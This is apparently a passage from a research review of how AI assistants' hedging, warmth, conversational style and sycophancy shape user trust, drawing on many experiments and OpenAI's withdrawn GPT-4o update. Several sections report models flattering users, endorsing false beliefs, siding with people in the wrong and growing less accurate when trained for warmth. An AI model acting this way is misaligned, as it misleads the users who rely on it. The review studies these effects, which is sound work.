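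A general disclaimer has the same weakness as indiscriminate hedging. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered trust on every part of the questionnaire. The messages did not change participants' confidence in deciding when to use such a model, which was high with or without them.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is more precise, and in the car-search experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, red highlighting prompted useful second queries. But the effect depends on how the doubt is marked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared answers that showed no uncertainty with answers that showed it for individual words, for relations between pieces of information, or for the whole answer. Participants' confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly between the four versions. However,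 people who saw uncertainty marked on words agreed with the model more, and were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it for relations (d = .34). Showing doubt can apparently encourage reliance, perhaps because the unmarked words seem reliable.

Hedging may also make people less willing to use the assistant. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered participants' intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although their beliefs about its ability and honesty hardly changed. A developer who judges an assistant by how much people want to use it would therefore have a reason to remove the hedges, even if they helped users give more correct answers.

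### Trust after confident errors

The harm from sounding confident appears when users learn that the answer was wrong. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The researchers measured trust by the size of the bet.

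In the normal version, the AI was right 70 percent of the time and usually showed higher confidence when it was right. Another version differed only in five consecutive answers after the tenth question, which were wrong but had confidence of 70 to 100 percent. These errors reduced the average bet by an estimated 1.4 cents. A single confident error reduced it by 0.5 cents, which could be due to chance.

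Trust recovered very slowly. On the last 20 questions, at least 25 questions after the final error, participants who had seen five confident errors bet an average of 5.3 cents, while those who had seen none bet 6.8. The first group could use the confidence figures again and judged the AI nearly as well, with 90 percent of their decisions correct compared with 92 percent. Their smaller bets cost them money in the game, but this caution may be sensible towards a system that could have another run of errors.

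Five correct answers given with low confidence damaged trust less than confident errors did, but they reduced later earnings almost as much. Earnings fell from 5.2 cents per question to 4.2 after the low-confidence answers and to 4.0 after the confident errors. Unnecessary doubt therefore also does lasting harm when users receive feedback.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with words instead of numbers. In another version of the Marvin game, 25 participants learned after each of 50 questions whether Marvin had been right. When he always sounded confident in right answers and doubtful in wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97 percent of the time. For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions. These participants chose correctly only 86 percent of the time in the last 30 questions, even though his wording now always matched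 his accuracy. A group that saw five doubtful right answers instead recovered to 98 percent.

How much trust an assistant loses for confident errors depends on feedback. In both games, participants learned the truth within seconds, so they soon discounted an unreliable "I'm certain." Without feedback, an assistant could gain trust by sounding confident and lose none for its mistakes. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence labels did raise perceived accuracy before participants learned the truth.

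The betting game also gave users a much better confidence signal than real models provide. Outside the run of misleading answers, every answer shown with confidence above 55 percent was right and every answer below 45 percent was wrong. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 78 percent for the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. The figures were not well calibrated, since answers shown at 70 percent were always right, but participants did well because the figures separated right answers from wrong ones and feedback let them learn what each figure meant.

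### Reliability figures in older automation

Older automation could offer users a number with a firmer basis. Engineers can measure the reliability of a target-detection aid by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. A user who is told that the aid is right 80 percent of the time knows how well it performed in those tests, even without having seen it work.

Such a figure describes the system as a whole and does not show which of its answers are wrong. Some later AI systems also displayed their confidence in each prediction. A review of this work by Kim and colleagues cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence helped people classify the sentiment of texts and answer questions more accurately. In another, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, a graph of the uncertainty about house prices made people slow down and think more analytically.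 An assistant's "I'm certain" resembles these displays because it concerns a single answer, but possibly nobody has counted how often answers with that phrase are right.

Telling people how often a chatbot is correct does not necessarily change their trust in it much. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a 2025 study by Kellij and Kerstholt from the Dutch research organisation TNO, 606 participants watched a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a fire. Some participants received no information about the chatbot's reliability. Others learned that it was about 75 percent correct, and some of these also saw its statements in dark or light blue to show which were more certain. The chatbot's language also varied between human-like and machine-like.

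Neither language style nor reliability information had a significant effect on trust in the main analysis. Trust differed by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale between the two language styles. Participants who received only the general reliability figure trusted the chatbot about 0.24 points less than those who received no information, a small difference (d of about .22). Kellij and Kerstholt report p = .072 for the overall effect of reliability information, but the test statistic they print corresponds to a p of about .044, so the result for reliability information is better evidence of a small effect than of no effect.

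Participants given no reliability information guessed that the chatbot was about 69 percent reliable, so the 75 percent figure was slightly better than they expected. The small fall in trust may have been a reaction to the reminder that the chatbot could be wrong. Only about half of those given just the general figure later remembered receiving any reliability information, which would also have weakened the figure's effect. Because participants watched someone else use the chatbot and never learned the outcome, they could not test the figure against experience.

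The strongest predictor of trust in the study was how intelligent the chatbot seemed. This agrees with the older finding about perceived ability, but the same caution applies because participants rated the chatbot's intelligence and their trust in it in one sitting.

A developer could give an assistant's phrases a basis similar to that of older reliability figures by asking it questions with known answers and counting how often it is right after "I'm certain" and after "I think". One figure was enough for users of a detection aid, which did a single task. But people ask the same assistant about leases, drug doses and capital cities, and the counts would apply only to questions like those in the test.

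## Warmth, conversational style and human likeness

An assistant might open its answer about a lease clause with "That sounds stressful, let's look at it together." This may make the tenant more willing to rely on the answer, because people judge advisers by their apparent intentions as well as their knowledge. It may have this effect even though it gives no information about the clause and, unlike "I'm certain", doesn't claim that the answer is right.

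### Ability, goodwill and stock beliefs about machines

Trust based on ability and trust based on feeling, which Glikson and Woolley called cognitive and emotional trust, do not always go together. A tenant may trust a brusque solicitor's reading of the lease without liking the solicitor or sensing goodwill.

Questionnaires often combine judgements of an adviser's knowledge and intentions. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used one in *AI talking science* that covers expertise, integrity and benevolence, so the same total score can come from respect for the adviser's knowledge or belief in their good intentions.

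*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. Conversational style is the back-and-forth form of a chat, which can be warm or cool. Human likeness is broader and includes features such as a name, a picture or a pause before replying. Experiments often change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one had an effect.

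People also have stock beliefs about machines, which they use as a mental shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic. The positive version is that machines are objective and free of human bias, and the negative version is that they work mechanically, cannot make subjective judgements and do not understand feelings. The same person can hold both. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 291 US participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall, but preferred AI for spotting telltale signs in the wording of a post and humans for piecing together evidence.

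Given these beliefs, a human-like style could raise trust by making an assistant seem less mechanical, or lower trust by making it seem less objective.

### False health answers in a conversational style

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to believe false health information. They told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a set of samples and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Some of the false claims were extreme, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

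The researchers also varied how participants could verify the answer. One group had no way to do so, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before continuing.

Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, people's usual reservations about machines. The conversational assistant seemed less mechanical, so these reservations had less influence on participants.

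The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked to verify the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of participants verified the answer when they had the choice.

People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start. A better test would compare everyone who had the compulsory button, including the more trusting participants, with the group that had no button.

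The effect of style is better established than its explanation. In an earlier conference summary of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence, the sense of being with another person. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024) supports that account. Its participants watched or listened to what appeared to be someone else's search for information. They found conversational agents more credible than static text, and feelings of social presence statistically explained part of the difference. People who feel they are talking to someone probably think less about the limits of machines, so the two explanations may describe the same change.

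Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether a conversational style makes people believe everything more readily or makes them worse at telling true answers from false ones.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 participants in Poland four short health texts, laid out as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two texts made true claims, such as that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections, and two made false ones, such as that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

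| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

People found the false claims more believable in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article (d of about .45), but the format made no significant difference to how believable they found the true ones. In the noticing model, this corresponds to a lower q with little change in f, meaning that people missed more errors without becoming more accepting of correct answers.

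The forum post raised the credibility of false claims even more, so the effect is not unique to AI. Conversation may encourage people to attend to the gist and the speaker's manner, while an article may invite closer reading. But the formats also differed in other ways, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had a username that suggested expertise in health. The study also used only two true and two false claims, too few to rule out that something about those particular claims affected the results.

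Among participants who saw the ChatGPT format, those who used language models often found the texts about as credible as those who used them rarely. The correlation between frequency of use and perceived credibility was .01.

### A chatbot, a scientist and a disclaimer

Greussing and colleagues found that people trusted a human expert more than a chatbot that gave the same information. They had expected the opposite, which would follow if people believed that machines are more objective than humans. In February 2024, they showed 1,059 participants in Germany the same correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt".

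On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 on average and the chatbot's at 5.11 (d of about .50). They also found the same text more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96, d of about .33). Participants rated the scientist as more objective too, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the difference in trustworthiness.

That last step is uncertain because perceived objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related (a standardized coefficient of .85) that the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same opinion. The human source was also a professor rather than an ordinary person, so participants may have responded to the title as much as to the fact that the source was human. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a language model's answers more readily than those of human advisers.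 Those experiments measured reliance in a conversation, whereas the sunscreen experiment measured opinions about a chat that participants only read.

Greussing and colleagues also varied how the information appeared. Some participants saw it appear gradually, like a live chat with typing indicators, and others saw it all at once under headings. The team expected the live chat to seem less objective, as the positive machine heuristic would suggest for a chatbot, but participants rated it as more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether the source was the chatbot or the scientist. One possible reason is that a quick reply seems to leave less time to invent a misleading one. Speed may be a reasonable sign of honesty in a person, but a language model can produce a false answer as quickly as a true one.

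The team's other experiment, with 508 participants in October 2023, tested a disclaimer. Half the participants read that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the chatbot's trustworthiness (d of about .14) or on the credibility of the information. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had seen the disclaimer, but excluding them did not change the result.

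Existing attitudes mattered far more. The link between a positive attitude towards chatbots and how trustworthy people found this one was equivalent to a correlation of about .48. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found a similar pattern when US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Replies with a more positive tone tended to seem more credible, but credibility depended mainly on differences between participants, such as how far they accepted the scientific consensus.

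The sunscreen answers were correct, so ignoring the disclaimer did not harm participants. When answers were badly wrong, Liao and Sundar's warning icon had as little effect as that disclaimer.

### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

A warm assistant may seem to have feelings, and many people worry that users who believe it does will trust it too much. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten experience, such as happiness and fear. Participants also rated how likely ChatGPT was to be conscious.

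In a separate task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants were alone. When the advice disagreed with their answer, they switched 58 percent of the time, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

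Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often, by about three percentage points for every ten points on the 100-point intelligence scale. Those who attributed more feeling to it followed its advice somewhat less often. The team suggests that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. This effect may depend on the task, since a machine that seems to have feelings could be less persuasive on factual questions, such as the population of Colombia, but more persuasive on personal problems, such as a failing marriage.

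Participants who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = .25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −.10). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that believing a machine is conscious makes people rely on it.

These are correlations, so they do not show that making an assistant seem more emotional would lower reliance. People who readily attribute feelings to machines may differ from others in many ways. Few participants attributed much feeling to ChatGPT, and the average was 12 out of 100.

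Colombatto and colleagues also found that the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice had almost no relation to how often participants followed it (r = .06) or to how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was (r = .05). However, accuracy varied only modestly between participants, and they never learned which answers were right. Participants' belief in ChatGPT's ability did predict how often they followed its advice.

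### Human likeness in older and newer studies

Yu's average correlation of .32 between human likeness and trust averages over both studies that asked people how human an AI seemed and studies that changed its design. The first kind can produce a correlation even if human-like design has no effect on trust.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States hold open conversations in their own languages with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers varied two sets of chatbot features: presentation (a human name and emoji, informal language, and replies of varying speed and length) and social behaviour (including empathy, warmth and follow-up questions).

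Participants rated the chatbot with both sets of features 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the chatbot with neither, but not significantly more intelligent or competent. The features also did not consistently raise trust, measured either by questionnaire or by a game in which participants could entrust money to a partner. The same features could raise trust in one country and lower it in another.

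A friendlier manner did not change perceived ability, which has the closest relation to trust in the older research. This helps to explain the finding about trust. Any effect of the design had to come through feeling, and cultures may differ more in what they want from a machine emotionally. Glikson and Woolley had already concluded that human likeness mattered mainly for emotional trust.

This also fits the small difference Kellij and Kerstholt found between human-like and machine-like language in a chatbot for first responders. It fits less well with Liao and Sundar's results, but they measured whether people believed a particular health claim, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used casual conversations on non-sensitive topics. A conversational style may increase people's acceptance of a doubtful claim more than their trust in the assistant as a whole.

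The older average of .32 therefore poorly predicts what will happen when a developer makes an assistant friendlier. It probably reflects people's stated impressions more than their reliance, and it averages over differences between countries and tasks.

### How training for warmth affects accuracy

In the experiments on users, the researchers could change an assistant's manner without changing its answers, but in a real model the same training affects both. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate.

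The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o itself and a small version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

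The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. The originals had error rates between 4 and 35 percent, so the relative increase was often large. The increase also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| What the message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
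|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathized and agreed. The paper's abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, which is much higher than these averages and seems to describe the worst cases.

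Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People often soften or avoid unpleasant truths to protect a relationship, so warm text may also be less frank, and a model may learn both habits together. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and further training may then amplify that preference.

Any additional training can damage a model, so as a check, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers on average, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

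Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models on the original replies, without changing their tone. These models also became less reliable, often by as much as those trained on warm replies. On medical exam questions, accuracy in the three models fell by 2, 3 and 10 points after training on the original replies, and by 3, 4 and 9 points after training on warm ones. The team attributes the decline to the difference between casual conversations and exam questions, which causes a model to lose skills that the training does not exercise.

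Their control is useful because a cold rewrite is itself a change of style and might have helped the models. But it does not settle the question, because Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their three models had only about 8 billion parameters. Small models seem to lose more ability in further training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only model in the Oxford team's study whose general knowledge score clearly fell.

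The tests differed as well. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and common falsehoods, which leave little room to soften an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also found little or no loss on multiple-choice general knowledge in their larger models. They found the losses when models answered in their own words, as assistants normally do.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can do harm. In a second experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, and most of the damage disappeared, even when all the replies were warm. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training that used a warm tone only for emotional support and a firmer or more professional tone elsewhere gave higher scores than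 uniform warmth in every case. So the dispute is partly about how much of the damage comes from warmth, which probably depends on whether the question tempts the model to please someone.

Warmth need not reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues also changed the tone through instructions instead of training. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73 to 62 percent. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it scored higher than with any other instruction they tried.

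### When errors increase but users notice fewer

Warmth can therefore affect trust directly, by making people feel that an assistant means well. It can also act indirectly, by making them read less carefully or feel less inclined to check. The mirror-test experiment found an indirect effect of warmth on overreliance. If warmth also makes the model less accurate, users should come to trust it less, but a conversational style may make the extra errors harder to notice.

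The noticing model shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose, with invented starting values, that an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that users notice 40 percent of its errors and wrongly reject 10 percent of its correct answers. They will think it is wrong 13 percent of the time. Now suppose a warmer version's error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher, the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and users notice only 25 percent of its errors because they read less critically.

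The true error rate has risen from 10 to 17.4 percent, but users perceive a rate of .10 + .174 × (.25 − .10), or about 12.6 percent. Users now accept 13 wrong answers per 100 answers, up from 6. A developer who judged the change by users' impressions would conclude that the assistant had become slightly more accurate.

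## Agreement and flattery

A tenant who asks an assistant about a lease clause often already has a reading in mind and may put it in the question: "This means the landlord pays for the boiler, doesn't it?" If the assistant replies "Yes, exactly", the tenant may trust both the answer and the assistant more. But the assistant might also have agreed with a tenant who read the clause the other way.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In everyday use, the word implies a motive, such as a wish to gain favour. Researchers who study language models mostly use it for a pattern in what the models write, whatever the cause.

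A sycophantic model may endorse a false belief the user has stated. It may also abandon a correct answer when the user objects, even without an argument, or praise the user's work or conduct too highly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a factual or logical error, but only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or character. They also surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count, especially subtle ones such as softened criticism.

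A model can show one form of sycophancy and not another. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in a test of how they respond to people seeking personal advice.

### Agreement from older machines

An alarm or a robot arm does not adjust its output to please its operator. In Rice and Hunt's detection task, the aid made its recommendation before the image appeared, so it could not depend on what the participant thought of the image. If the participant then saw a target that the aid had reported, two separate judgements agreed, and the participant had good reason to think better of the aid.

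Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by how often it agreed with their own confident answers, which is sensible if the model's predictions do not depend on the user's opinion. The closest older counterpart to a sycophantic assistant is probably a shopping system that learns a customer's taste, but such a system is supposed to predict that taste. An assistant explaining a lease clause should give the same answer whatever the tenant hopes it means.

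### How a user mistakes agreement for competence

Suppose the clause actually makes the tenant pay for the boiler. The tenant is 80 percent sure that the landlord pays, and has never asked the assistant a legal question before. They think it is equally likely to be a good adviser, which is right 95 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60 percent of the time. They state their reading, and the assistant confirms it and adds a plausible sentence about landlords' duties. (All the numbers are invented.)

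If the assistant had judged the clause independently, a good adviser would agree with the tenant with probability .8 × .95 + .2 × .05, or .77. A poor adviser would agree with probability .8 × .6 + .2 × .4, or .56. By Bayes' rule, agreement would raise the chance that the assistant is a good adviser from 50 percent to .77 / (.77 + .56), or about 58 percent, and the tenant's confidence in their own reading from 80 to 93 percent. If the assistant agreed on five separate questions, and the tenant was equally sure of each, the chance that it is a good adviser would rise to about 83 percent.

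Suppose the assistant agrees with whatever the tenant says. It would have agreed even if the tenant was wrong or it couldn't interpret a lease, so its agreement should not have changed the tenant's confidence in their own reading or in the assistant's ability. The tenant's arithmetic was sound, but they wrongly assumed that the assistant had reached its answer independently. They are unlikely to discover the mistake soon because they now see less reason to check.

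People who are most sure of their own answer can infer the most about an assistant's quality when it agrees with them. A tenant who has no idea what the clause means learns nothing about the assistant's quality when it agrees with their guess, because good and poor advisers would agree equally often. If the tenant is 95 percent sure, one agreement raises the chance that the adviser is good to about 61 percent.

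The error can grow over a conversation if the user returns with a bolder version of the same idea. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become increasingly confident in a false idea because a chatbot keeps validating it.

A user could expose the problem by asking the opposite question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes in either case. But someone who has noticed that films seem longer would rarely think to ask whether they are getting shorter, so they see only one of the two replies.

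### How training on ratings rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback probably contributes to sycophancy. Raters tend to choose a truthful answer over one that confirms their mistake, but they sometimes choose the confirming answer when it is well written. A rater who doesn't know the truth, like a user without feedback, can easily mistake agreement for accuracy. Over many ratings, a model can therefore learn to agree because agreement earns higher scores. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic.

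The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

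The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

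The case shows that a company can collect favourable ratings for a model that it soon has to withdraw. It is weaker evidence about trust, because OpenAI described whether users liked the model, not whether they believed it. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the new reward contributed.

### Support in personal conflicts

The largest experiments on sycophancy and trust concern disputes between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

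The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The team instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

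The table shows the estimated difference between supportive and critical replies in the live conversations and in one of the experiments with imagined disputes. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the other scales from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
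| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's capability and reliability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morality and integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants found the model more likable when it agreed with them, and they also rated it as more capable and dependable, as the tenant in the worked example did. In the imagined disputes, only the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. If that verdict is a fair guide to who was in the wrong, participants had more trust in the competence of the model that misjudged the dispute.

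For the real conflicts, the difference of 0.43 corresponds to a d of about .3, based on its confidence interval, or a correlation of about .15. The average correlation between performance and trust in the experiments Yu pooled was the same. Taking the user's side therefore affected trust about as much as performance typically did in older experiments, although the two figures come from very different designs.

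Part of the difference may come from criticism lowering trust rather than support raising it. Being told that one's conduct was morally unacceptable could make anyone think less of an adviser. The experiments had no neutral condition to separate the two effects, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The team also did not know who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some supportive replies may have been fair.

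Participants did not seem to recognize the support as automatic. They described the supportive model with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the supportive reply influenced participants more if they thought the adviser was objective. Participants trusted the reply more when they were told a human had written it, but this did not significantly change how much it influenced their view of the dispute.

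### Agreement with and without praise

Praise can make agreement look less sincere. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 US participants discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. With some participants, the chatbot adapted to their opinion and argued for it, while with others it kept presenting both sides. In each group, its tone was either full of praise or neutral. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

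| Tone | Chatbot adopted the user's view | Chatbot presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement lowered the chatbot's perceived authenticity by about a third of a standard deviation when it came with praise, and raised it by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the tone was neutral. Both differences are modest. In the comments, 26 participants who met the praising, agreeing chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant who met the neutral, agreeing chatbot doubted that its programming had made it agree, and wrote instead, "I think I was making good points".

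The evidence that this combination affects trust is less direct. Sun and Wang inferred the effect from a statistical model in which tone and agreement change authenticity, which then changes trust. The estimated effect on cognitive trust was small, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero (−.37 to −.01). Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral one 4.81. The result is plausible but needs repeating with a clearer difference in tone.

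Agreement and praise also had effects that favoured trust. Participants felt less irritation and resistance when the chatbot adopted their view, and those who felt less resistance tended to trust its competence more. Praise increased the chatbot's social presence, which was also associated with higher trust. An agreeing assistant can therefore gain trust by being pleasant to talk to and lose it by seeming insincere, and the net effect depends on how obvious the flattery is.

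### Exaggerated agreement on factual questions

Users may trust an assistant less if it agrees with everything they say. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 participants three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave their own answer, consulted a language model, then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with them. All participants had to use the model for the first question, but it was optional for the other two.

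Of the 50 participants with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Stated trust rose among users of ordinary ChatGPT and fell among users of the agreeing version, although no questionnaire item fell by more than one point out of five.

Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after every question, to separate distrust of the model's agreement from distrust of its errors. In the group with the agreeing model, stated trust fell significantly among participants who saw the correct answers (p = .0016) but not among those who did not (p = .26). Each half had about 25 people, so this does not prove that seeing the answers made the difference.

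However, people could notice the problem without feedback. Of the 16 participants who never saw the correct answers and still followed the agreeing model throughout, 15 said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason. They could follow the model without trusting it because it repeated the answer they had already given.

The experiment probably exaggerates how well people detect sycophancy. Carro acknowledges that the model's agreement was extreme, and excluded another 70 participants because they had not followed the instructions or because the model had not been sycophantic. Many participants noticed something abnormal and blamed the custom version of ChatGPT or the wording they had to use with it. Ordinary ChatGPT presumably also gave more correct answers, so its users had more than one reason to trust it.

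### Stronger opinions and higher self-regard

Sycophancy can also make people more confident in themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, using four political topics and four language models. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain. It also made them more likely to rate themselves as better than average, and they tended to see the chatbot as unbiased.

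The team separated validating the user from presenting facts for only one side, both of which agreeable chatbots do. As Ye and colleagues summarize the results, validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme. A chatbot could therefore gain people's goodwill through validation without changing their opinions, or make their opinions more extreme by presenting one-sided facts in a dry tone, without flattering them.

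These effects came from chatbots that the researchers made agreeable on purpose. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann tested how ordinary levels of sycophancy affect decisions. They gave 1,510 US participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

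The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved participants away from that leaning, bringing the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In a survey of 249 experts, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The likely explanation is that participants could already think of reasons for their own view, so they learned more from the opposing considerations, even though the chatbot raised fewer of them.

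Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. These tiny differences are in the opposite direction from those in the experiments on personal conflicts. On tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making participants more certain of their choices.

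### Why the results conflict

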